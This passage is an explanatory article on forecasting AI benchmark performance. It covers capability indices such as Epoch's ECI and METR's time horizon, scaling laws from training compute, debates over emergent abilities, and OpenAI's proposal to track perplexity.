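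Hardy and colleagues then estimated how much each factor increases with model size. They adjusted for how developers had tuned each model and who had submitted it, because many entries are modified copies of the same few originals. A model with ten times as many parameters scored roughly one standard deviation higher on the general factor. Among the benchmark factors, only MMLU-Pro's rose much with size, by about half a standard deviation. That makes sense because MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, and larger models can store more facts.

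To measure how stable such a slope is, Hardy and colleagues use the index

$$R = \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $\beta$ is the average slope and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the slope between settings. For the general factor, $R$ is 0.97, which means that the slope typically varies by about 18% of its average value. For raw benchmark scores $R$ is 0.53, and the slope varies by 94%. A forecaster who took the average slope for raw scores and applied it to a particular benchmark could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

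The 0.53 for raw scores and the 0.97 for the general factor are not directly exchangeable, as Hardy and colleagues say. The raw-score figure counts variation between benchmarks, model designs and contributors, while the general-factor figure comes from the spread of the slope over repeated samples of questions. More than half of the variation in the raw slope involves differences between benchmarks, which a single general factor cannot have by definition. Leaving out those differences would raise the 0.53 to about 0.70, which is still well below 0.97, but much of the gap comes from how the two figures are defined.

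The general factor is also least trustworthy for the top models, which matter most in forecasting the frontier. The leaderboard's ranking and the ranking by general factor agreed well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by general factor. The sample contains only open models, and the results might differ for the strongest commercial ones.

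### What a forecaster can do with a high correlation

A high correlation between benchmarks justifies using a model's results on some of them to estimate its score on another. Kearns tested this in a way that resembles forecasting. For each of 19 tasks, Kearns estimated models' capabilities from the other 18, fitted the relationship between those capabilities and the lowest 80% of scores on the task, and used it to predict the top 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with Kearns's own factor method, a difference that could be due to chance. Predictions from model size alone had an error of 3.56. Both methods had lower errors on the scores they were fitted to, at 0.91 and 0.86 respectively.

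The estimates will still be rough. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.73, knowing a model's score on one reduces the typical error in guessing the other by about a third. If all 12 of Ilić and Gignac's tests correlated at exactly their average of 0.73, knowing 11 of them would reduce the error on the twelfth by a little under half.

A rank correlation does not show how much scores will rise. If three models score 1%, 2% and 3% on one benchmark and 20%, 50% and 80% on another, the rank correlation is 1. A forecaster also needs each benchmark's loading and difficulty, and must estimate them from enough models to fit the curve reliably.

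A correlation across models also doesn't imply that forecast errors will be correlated. Suppose the best score on each of two benchmarks goes from a logit of −2 to a logit of 2 over four years. The first rises by 1.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5 in successive years, and the second by 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The two series correlate at 0.94. A forecaster who predicts a rise of 1 on both benchmarks every year will always be half a logit too low on one and half a logit too high on the other, so the errors correlate at −1.

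Conversely, a new training method might lift every benchmark above its trend in the same year, even benchmarks on which current models rank in quite different orders. A forecaster cannot distinguish these cases from a table of models and scores, and needs predictions and outcomes for several benchmarks at a series of dates.

Whether forecast errors are independent or shared affects how much confidence to place in a set of forecasts. If ten benchmark forecasts have independent errors of one logit each, the error in their average is about 0.3 logits. If the errors are entirely shared, the average's error is still one logit, and someone who forecasts each benchmark separately may not notice that the errors are shared.

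## How does a forecast from a general capability index work?

A forecaster extends the trend in the best models' values on a general capability index, then converts the predicted value into a score on each benchmark. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes with the method of Ho and colleagues. METR's time horizon, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, is similar but uses one family of tasks instead of dozens of benchmarks.

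### Building the index

The scores are the only known quantities in Ho and colleagues' equation. Their method finds the values of each model's capability $C_m$ and each benchmark's difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$ that best reproduce those scores.

The original data set had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and the rest from companies and public leaderboards, where set-ups vary.

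A standard least-squares program then adjusts all the unknowns together to minimise

$$\sum_{m,b}\left(s_{m,b} - \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))\right)^2 + \text{penalty}$$

where $s_{m,b}$ is the actual score. The penalty (regularisation) grows with the squares of the fitted values and discourages extreme ones. Without it, a model that got 100% on every benchmark it took would have infinite capability.

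The equation does not fix the scale, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the slope of one benchmark, the common-sense language test WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on its public index, so one unit of the original scale is worth about 24 index points.

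The index can compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one, and both slopes are 1. Those scores are logits of 2.2 and −2.2, so A is 2.2 above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 2.2 below that of the hard one, and the two difficulties are 4.4 apart. If model B took only the easy benchmark and model C took only the hard one, and both scored 50%, C is 4.4 above B.

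This comparison depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, A's 10% would put it only 1.1 below that benchmark's difficulty, and the gap between B and C would shrink to 3.3. Slopes are hard to estimate when the models that took both benchmarks score near 0% or 100%. Epoch AI has published the scores behind the index for GSM8K (school-level word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath. Only five models in the published data took both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, scoring 82 to 92% on the first and 1 to 7% on the second. The rest of the link between these two has to come from other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

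The index now combines 41 benchmarks, and it ranked 198 models in June 2026, according to the news site ProPakistani. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results slightly change earlier values. For example, Claude Fable 5's value was 161 when it took the lead in June and 162.5 in the 1 September data.

### Turning the trend into a score

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or 13 index points (11 to 16). One year's rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise is close to a straight line, even though the method uses no information about release dates.

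FrontierMath can serve as an example of the second step. In Epoch AI's table, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index value of 133.6 and a score of 2%, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 149.6 and 27%. The logits of the two scores are −3.89 and −0.99. The benchmark's slope is the rise in logits divided by the rise in the index:

$$\alpha = \frac{-0.99 - (-3.89)}{149.6 - 133.6} = 0.18$$

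GPT-5's logit then puts it 0.99/0.18, or 5.5 points, below the benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore 155.1. A year of progress at 13.1 points would take the frontier from 149.6 to 162.7, and the predicted score is

$$\sigma(0.18 \times (162.7 - 155.1)) = \sigma(1.37) = 80\%$$

The forecast is 72% or 87% at the two ends of the trend's interval. The S-curve adds about as much uncertainty. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 1% instead of 2%, the forecast would be 87%, and if it had scored 3%, the forecast would be 74%. Epoch AI fits each curve to many models, so a single score matters less, but the slope is still uncertain when few models have done well on the benchmark.

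Ho and colleagues mention this use of their index only briefly. They think it could help most with benchmarks that few models have taken, but they warn that forecasters should first check whether the benchmark depends on a specialised skill. If it does, they suggest extrapolating that benchmark's own scores instead.

### How well the index fits

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that predictions explain. The equation's average $R^2$ is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The method had already used these scores to estimate capabilities, so the figures measure how well one number summarises a model, not how well the method forecasts.

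Ho and colleagues also tested how well the index predicts METR's time horizon, which is not part of the index. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models, then predicted the horizons of the others, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. Using GPQA Diamond scores instead of the index gave 0.75. Of the 38 benchmarks, 20 had too few models in common with METR's data for this test, and the median for the other 18 was 0.62. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average. Six benchmarks beat the index, including FrontierMath with 0.97, but none had more than 13 models to test on.

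This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because capability and time horizons both rise with release date. Ge and colleagues report that for METR's 15 frontier models, a straight line fitted to release date alone has an $R^2$ of 0.98. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.98 was computed on the same models METR used to fit the line. Still, the index may add little when predicting the next frontier model's time horizon. It should help more with models behind the frontier, whose capability is harder to predict from their release dates.

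### The acceleration of 2024

To test how well a forecast would have worked in the past, Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. They chose that date because it was the hardest case. The forecast slightly underestimated the next year's progress, and every model that set a new record after that date was a reasoning model.

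The size of the forecast error depends on the data used to fit the trend. Epoch AI has since fitted a line to the record-setting models without reasoning training from March 2023 to February 2025. The line rises by 6 points a year and would have reached about 138 in August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 150. On the FrontierMath curve above, an index value of 138 corresponds to a score of about 4%, but GPT-5 scored 27%.

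When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend to change slope once, the best fit rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates the change in the index to April 2024, and finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon in October 2024. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model, so either the date is imprecise or something other than reasoning models contributed to the acceleration. The method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

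### The 2025 projection so far

In October 2025, Ho and colleagues projected that the frontier would keep rising by 0.55 units a year, to about 4.4 units by October 2028. The table compares that rate with Epoch AI's values for later record-setting models. The table's projection starts from GPT-5's value of 150 and adds 13.1 points a year, and its range uses the low and high ends of the trend's interval.

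| Release | Model | Index value | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 153.7 (153.0–154.5) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 154.5 (153.7–155.5) |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 157.5 (156.2–159.2) |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.3 (157.6–161.3) |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 161.0 (159.0–163.4) |

The projection did well. GPT-5.5 Pro scored above the range, and every other model scored within it. Ho and colleagues estimated a steeper slope of 0.69 for the period after April 2024. That slope would have given 163.7 for June, about as far above the actual value as the main projection was below it.

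No model released between then and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came within 1.5 points. By mid-August the projection had reached 163.3. Pauses of this length are normal, since o1's record stood from December 2024 until the end of March 2025. The newest values are also uncertain by about three points either way, which is more than any of the gaps in the table. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

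For reasoning models, Epoch AI's own fitted line rises by 14 points a year and reaches 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176.

### METR's time horizon as an index

METR estimates each model's time horizon from its successes and failures on tasks that skilled people have also done. The equation is

$$p = \sigma(\beta(\log h - \log t))$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model completes a task, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ is a slope. The logarithm of $h$ corresponds to capability in the ECI, and the logarithm of $t$ to difficulty. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is 50%. With a slope of 1 and natural logarithms, a model whose time horizon is one hour completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

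The main difference is that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, while Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's method, calls this use of an outside scale the method's key idea. Using human times lets METR express capability in minutes, such as the 4 minutes it estimates for GPT-4, but limits it to a narrower range of tasks. The current suite has 228 tasks, nearly all of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

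According to METR figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the frontier time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, with a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days (107 to 161), or grown nearly sevenfold each year.

The ECI implies almost the same rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days or so. Epoch AI based this rule of thumb on METR's data, so the match is not independent evidence for either trend, but it suggests that the relation between the two has been stable.

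Long forecasts of time horizons are very sensitive to errors in the index. Ho and colleagues convert capability into a time horizon in minutes with the formula

$$h = \exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58)$$

The projection for October 2028 translates into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. With 168-hour weeks, the formula gives 11 weeks for a capability of 4.4 and 17 weeks for 4.5.

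Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. They estimated the difficulty of METR's original 170 tasks, along with tasks from other benchmarks, using only which models solved them. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of the time people need ($R^2$ = 0.81). They used this relationship to estimate time horizons without timing people on the new tasks, and found that the horizons doubled about every six months. Because they used METR's tasks and human times to set the scale, this is only partly independent support for METR's trend, although they describe it as independent.

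### Is the trend exponential or S-shaped?

Ge and colleagues argue that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. Their S-curve, fitted to the time horizons of the 15 frontier models, has its midpoint on 6 June 2025 and an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they minimised squared error in minutes, while METR minimised it in the logarithm of the time horizon. In minutes, a 10% error on a time horizon of 160 minutes counts 1,600 times as much as a 10% error on one of 4 minutes, so the newest few models largely determine the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

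New models soon exceeded this curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR's estimate for GPT-5, released two months after the midpoint, was a little over two hours, so the ceiling was at most about five hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours.

Ge and colleagues also propose a more elaborate model, which multiplies an S-curve for the capability of base models by another for the gains from reasoning training. The curves have midpoints in November 2024 and June 2026, and the model stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 before levelling off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last midpoint. An excellent exponential fit could therefore be followed by a plateau, or by continued growth if a new technique begins its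 own S-curve in time. They think only knowledge of the field can settle which is more likely. Epoch AI's published values end about six weeks after the model diverges from METR's exponential, which is too soon to tell which forecast is better.

### Does the scale have real units?

Critics of both measures argue that a graph of AI capability has no good vertical axis. The index ranks models, but the distances between them depend on the S-curve that Ho and colleagues assumed. Under their curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 equals a rise from 50% to 73%. A lopsided S-curve might fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. IQ tests have a similar problem, since the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by convention.

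The same advance can look much larger on one scale than on another. METR's time horizon estimate rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger gain in minutes than all earlier progress combined. On the ECI, the score rose from 150 to 155, or about four months of progress at the recent rate.

This is a serious problem for claims about whether AI progress is speeding up, but a smaller one for forecasts of benchmark scores, because the forecaster converts the index back into scores. The forecast depends on the frontier continuing to follow a straight line on the chosen scale. It has done so closely since late 2024, but no theory explains why it should. The choice of S-curve probably also matters little for the broad picture. Even ranks correlate with the original index values at about 0.97.

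### Do benchmarks follow the models?

People design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, which could distort the trend. Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The slopes of these benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If benchmarks increasingly favor what the newest models do best, the index will rise faster than broader capability.

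METR's tasks may have the same problem. Roughly the easiest quarter are single software actions, and the longer tasks probably separate models more sharply. The trend steepened at about the point where models moved from the first group to the second. The 2024 acceleration in both the index and the time horizon could therefore be a result of test design. The evidence is mixed. Epoch AI found the same acceleration in an index made only from mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, a single machine-learning benchmark with a shallow slope.

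Even without such drift, the index depends on the benchmarks that go into it. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Epoch AI adds that developers of open models seem to optimise for benchmarks more than other developers do, so the index may understate how far open models lag behind.

### Are the hardest benchmarks easier than they look?

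Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new, hard benchmarks, because nearly all scores on them lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve.

Suppose the best model scores 2% on a benchmark whose slope is 0.18, as in the FrontierMath example. The benchmark's difficulty is then 21.6 points above the model. At 14 points a year, the frontier would reach a score of 50% in about 18 months. If the true slope is twice as steep, the difficulty is only 10.8 points above the model and the frontier would get there in nine months, so a forecast based on the first slope would be much too pessimistic.

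### One number or several?

Models with nearly the same index value can get very different scores on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's table has eight results on OTIS Mock AIME from models with index values between 138.0 and 138.6. The four results from Claude models range from 36 to 47%, while the other four, from DeepSeek, xAI, OpenAI and Google models, range from 53 to 73%. The lowest and highest scores are 1.6 logits apart, a gap the index cannot explain.

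Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Epoch AI's Greg Burnham, which found that two principal components explain most of the variation in nearly the same data. The first resembles the index, and the second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", reflects strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

One response is to make a separate index for each field. Epoch AI publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but each includes only models that score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in its field.

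A four-axis version of the index instead scores every model on four abilities: solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks, and answering older kinds of test question. Each benchmark has a loading on each ability. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each ability, not just a single best estimate. It also includes groups of people as test-takers. A single scale cannot represent them alongside the models, because most people find abstract puzzles easy and specialist science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the reverse.

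The four-axis version predicts held-out scores much better than a single-axis version. But only 6% of test-taker and benchmark pairs have a score, so the data alone do not determine the axes. Repeated runs gave different answers until the researchers added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every ability, and that new models in a family tend to improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some groups of people differently from the rest.

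If recent trends continue, the best models will reach the level of experts in a field on the abstract puzzle axis by spring 2027. They have already passed every human group on the scientific knowledge axis. The interval around the puzzle forecast is several years wide, and nobody has yet tested the method by fitting it to older data and comparing its forecasts with the results of later models. The researchers made no forecast for the axis covering older question-answering tests, because frontier models have not been evaluated on the benchmarks that define it.

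## How does a forecast from computing power work?

To forecast a benchmark score from computing power, a forecaster projects how much compute developers will use to train future models and how much more efficiently they will use it, instead of extending a trend in past model performance. More training compute makes a model better at predicting text, and a model that predicts text better usually scores higher on benchmarks.

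### From compute to loss

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The loss measures how bad its predictions are. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.8 gives 0.22, and 0.4 gives 0.92. The loss is the average of these values over every token in a test text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so "log-perplexity" and "loss" are two names for the same number.

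Researchers train models of several sizes and fit a curve to their losses, known as a scaling law. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made the method famous with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A common form is

$$L(C) = \frac{c}{C^{\gamma}} + h$$

where $C$ is training compute, $h$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and $c$ and $\gamma$ come from the fit. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 2 7B has about 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations.

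Suppose $h$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the current model has a loss of 1.0. Ten times as much compute multiplies the part of the loss above $h$ by $10^{-0.1}$, or 0.79, so the loss falls to 0.90. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 0.82. The gains shrink, but predictably enough that a developer can train a few small models and use them to estimate the loss of a model that is too expensive to train more than once.

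### From loss to a benchmark score

A loss of 0.90 has little practical meaning, so forecasters relate it to benchmark scores. Many skip the loss and relate scores directly to compute. Within a family, meaning models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way, the logit of the score is roughly a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

$$\text{logit}(p) \approx \beta_f \log C + \alpha_f$$

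The subscript $f$ marks numbers that differ between families. The arithmetic is the same as in extrapolation over time, with compute in place of the date. If one model scores 20% and another in the same family scores 50% with ten times the compute, the next tenfold increase should bring the score to 80%.

To put a date on the 80%, the forecaster needs to know how fast compute grows. Developers also learn to do more with the same compute, so most forecasters multiply the two kinds of growth. This gives the growth in what is often called effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic progress. If developers use four times as much compute as a year ago and need only half as much to reach the same capability, effective compute has grown eightfold.

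### One year of growth in numbers

Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress on the original scale of their capability index, with the equation

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

where $C_m$ is now the model's capability, $F_m$ its training compute and $b$ the quality of its algorithms and data. They needed families in which only compute varies, and had enough data for three, all of them Meta's Llama models. The average $k$ was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units, or about 9 points on the public index. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 units a year. Getting that gain from compute alone would take $\exp(0.297/0.168)$, or about six times as much. In other words, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

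The same figures imply a growth rate for compute. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and subtracting 0.297 leaves about 0.25 for compute, which corresponds to growth of about 4.5 times a year. Epoch AI's direct estimate in 2024 was four to five times a year. Effective compute therefore grew about 27 times a year (4.5 × 6).

A 27-fold increase is 1.43 tenfold increases. In the example above, it would raise the best score from 50% to 88% in one year. Growth in compute alone would raise it to 71%.

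The sixfold estimate is uncertain, with a range from 1 to 50 times a year. Those extremes give results from 71% to 96% in the example, but this overstates the uncertainty because the errors partly cancel. A forecaster who underestimates how much compute helps will attribute the unexplained progress to algorithms, so the total stays close to the trend. The table shows this calculation for each Llama family, with the gains converted into points on the public index.

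| Family used for $k$ | $k$ | Algorithmic progress per year (95% interval) | Index gain if compute grows 4.5× | If it grows 2× | If it stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) | 14 | 12 | 10 |

While compute keeps growing at its past rate, all three families give nearly the same forecast, and so does extending the index. The estimates of algorithmic progress matter when compute growth changes. If growth stopped, the forecasts would range from 6 to 10 points a year, and even these figures are on the high side, because developers with no new compute would also have less compute for experiments.

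Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 estimate but had no strong reason to drop it. Their method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which they could not test.

The growth rate for 2026 is harder to establish because leading developers rarely disclose training compute. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, it plotted them against dates, though Raschka wanted compute on the horizontal axis. Ho and colleagues warn that growth in compute could slow, so forecasters who assume it will continue at 4.5 times a year in 2026 and beyond may be wrong.

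### Averages and single tasks

Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, tested how well compute predicts benchmark scores, using eleven model architectures whose training compute varied by a factor of 100,000. Owen fitted curves to the smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models with ten times as much compute. The mean error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard and 18 points for individual tasks from BIG-Bench, the larger collection it comes from.

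If the errors on BIG-Bench Hard's 23 tasks were independent, an error of 18 points on each task would leave an error of about 4 points in the average score. The actual error was 6 points, which suggests that many tasks shared some of the error, although the comparison is rough because the 18-point figure comes from a wider set of tasks. These models are now several generations old, and most of the tasks would not be hard for any frontier model today.

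Performance on a single task can be hard to predict even when the loss falls exactly as predicted. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied this problem in five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They first measured the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options summed to 1, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

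A model can have a lower loss than another and still do worse on a multiple-choice question, because its answer also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, and spreads the rest over words that are not among the options. A larger model gives the correct option 4% and the same wrong option 5%. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but gets the question wrong. A forecaster would therefore also have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with compute.

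### Do abilities appear suddenly?

On some tasks, scores stay near chance over a wide range of compute and then rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and gives multi-digit arithmetic as an example. If such jumps are real, forecasters can't predict the ability from smaller models, which all score near chance.

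Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric creates many of the jumps. For example, if a model doing addition gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with the same probability, independently of the others, then as its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Giving credit only for whole answers therefore makes steady improvement per digit look like a sudden jump. A test with too few questions has a similar effect, because it cannot distinguish a 1% success rate from zero.

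The reply makes the jump easier to forecast, because accuracy per digit was already rising before it. The jump still matters to a user who needs the whole sum to be correct, since the model goes from useless to fairly good. Forecasting this way requires a measure that rises smoothly, which is harder to find for multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, but it did little to restore the link with compute. They also cite a claim by Du and colleagues that forecasters can predict these abilities only once the loss has fallen below a certain threshold.

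Part of the argument depends on how many models researchers have. Ruan and colleagues point out that with five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, a smooth but steep S-curve looks like a jump. Training more models of intermediate size would fill the gaps but is very expensive, and Ruan and colleagues found a cheaper way to fill them.

### Observational scaling laws

Hundreds of public models already exist, but they come from different families, and the same compute yields different capability in each. Ruan and colleagues assume that all models share one small set of capabilities and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them. Three equations express this:

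$$\text{logit}(E_m) \approx \beta^\top S_m + \alpha$$

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^\top S_m$$

In the first equation, $E_m$ is the error rate of model $m$ on the benchmark the forecaster cares about, and $S_m$ is a short list of numbers describing the model's capabilities. The product $\beta^\top S_m$ is a weighted sum of those numbers, with the same weights for every family.

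The second equation relates capability to training compute $C_m$. Only this equation depends on the model's family, through $\theta_f$ (how much capability rises for a given increase in compute) and $\nu_f$ (the family's starting point). Suppose capability is a single number that rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in compute in two families, and the second family starts 0.5 higher. The second family's models then need about 3.2 ($10^{0.5}$) times less compute to match the first family's.

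The third equation relates the capabilities to the error rates $B_{i,m}$ on ordinary benchmarks, so the researchers can calculate $S_m$ from published scores without knowing anything about a model's training. Substituting the second equation into the first gives an ordinary scaling law for each family, with its own slope and intercept. Ruan and colleagues can therefore express any model's capability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

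They tested the third equation on 77 pretrained models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. The first principal component, which is close to an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. The second component emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. To test the second equation, they plotted the first component against the logarithm of compute. Within each family the points lay close to a straight line, with an $R^2$ above 0.9.

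The first equation makes the forecasts. Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the 30 that used more. They chose four tasks from the literature on emergence: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter, because many models under the usual limit already did well, and removed GSM8K from the inputs. The capability measures predicted where scores would rise sharply, even when the equation was fitted to models that barely beat chance. Training compute was a much worse predictor, probably because an operation adds more capability in some model families than in others.

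Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model of the time. The predictions held up, which is better evidence than the split between small and large models because nobody could have tuned the method to models that did not exist yet.

A smaller test covered agents, using AgentBench and AgentBoard, which measure how well a model carries out tasks over many steps, such as operating a computer system. Ruan and colleagues held out the best tenth of the models on each benchmark. These were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. A fit to the weaker models predicted the held-out scores accurately, although the two groups differed in performance by more than 10%. Programming ability had a large weight in the fit for both benchmarks. Three predictions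 are too few to show how large the errors usually are.

Unlike a forecast based on compute, this method requires the model to exist already, because someone has to run GPT-4 on the simple benchmarks before the equations can predict its score as an agent. To forecast a future model, the forecaster has to use the second equation to estimate its capabilities from its compute, which brings back the uncertainty about model families. Models have also saturated most of the eight benchmarks, so a forecaster today would need harder ones to tell frontier models apart.

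### What weakened compute as a predictor

Developers keep secret how much compute they used to train many of the most important models. Ruan and colleagues had no compute figures for GPT-4 or Claude 2, so they could not compare their agent forecasts with forecasts based on compute.

The standard formula also counts only parameters and pretraining tokens. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers after pretraining, and the computing power used to let models reason at length before they answer. Developers have spent more on both since late 2024. Two models with the same pretraining can differ greatly in capability, and one model can score differently depending on how long it reasons.

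Distillation is a further problem because developers can train a small model on a larger model's answers, and the small model's capability then depends partly on the compute used for the larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason.

A forecaster could still use an imperfect measure if its errors stayed constant. But reinforcement learning grew from a minor to a major part of frontier training within about two years, so a curve fitted to 2023 models describes models that were built differently from newer ones.

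### Perplexity as a single yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that developers should track perplexity, a measure that avoids some of these problems, and use it to set common limits. Developers would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, and a developer can report it without revealing either.

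OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on code from its own software that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical (geometric average) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

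Most of the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

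The measurement may exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI switched tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a passage takes 100 tokens under one tokenizer, with a loss of 0.90 per token, and 90 tokens under the other, an equally skilled model would have a loss of 1.00 per token under the second. Real improvement around the time of the switch could therefore be missing from the chart. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts this explains the acceleration.

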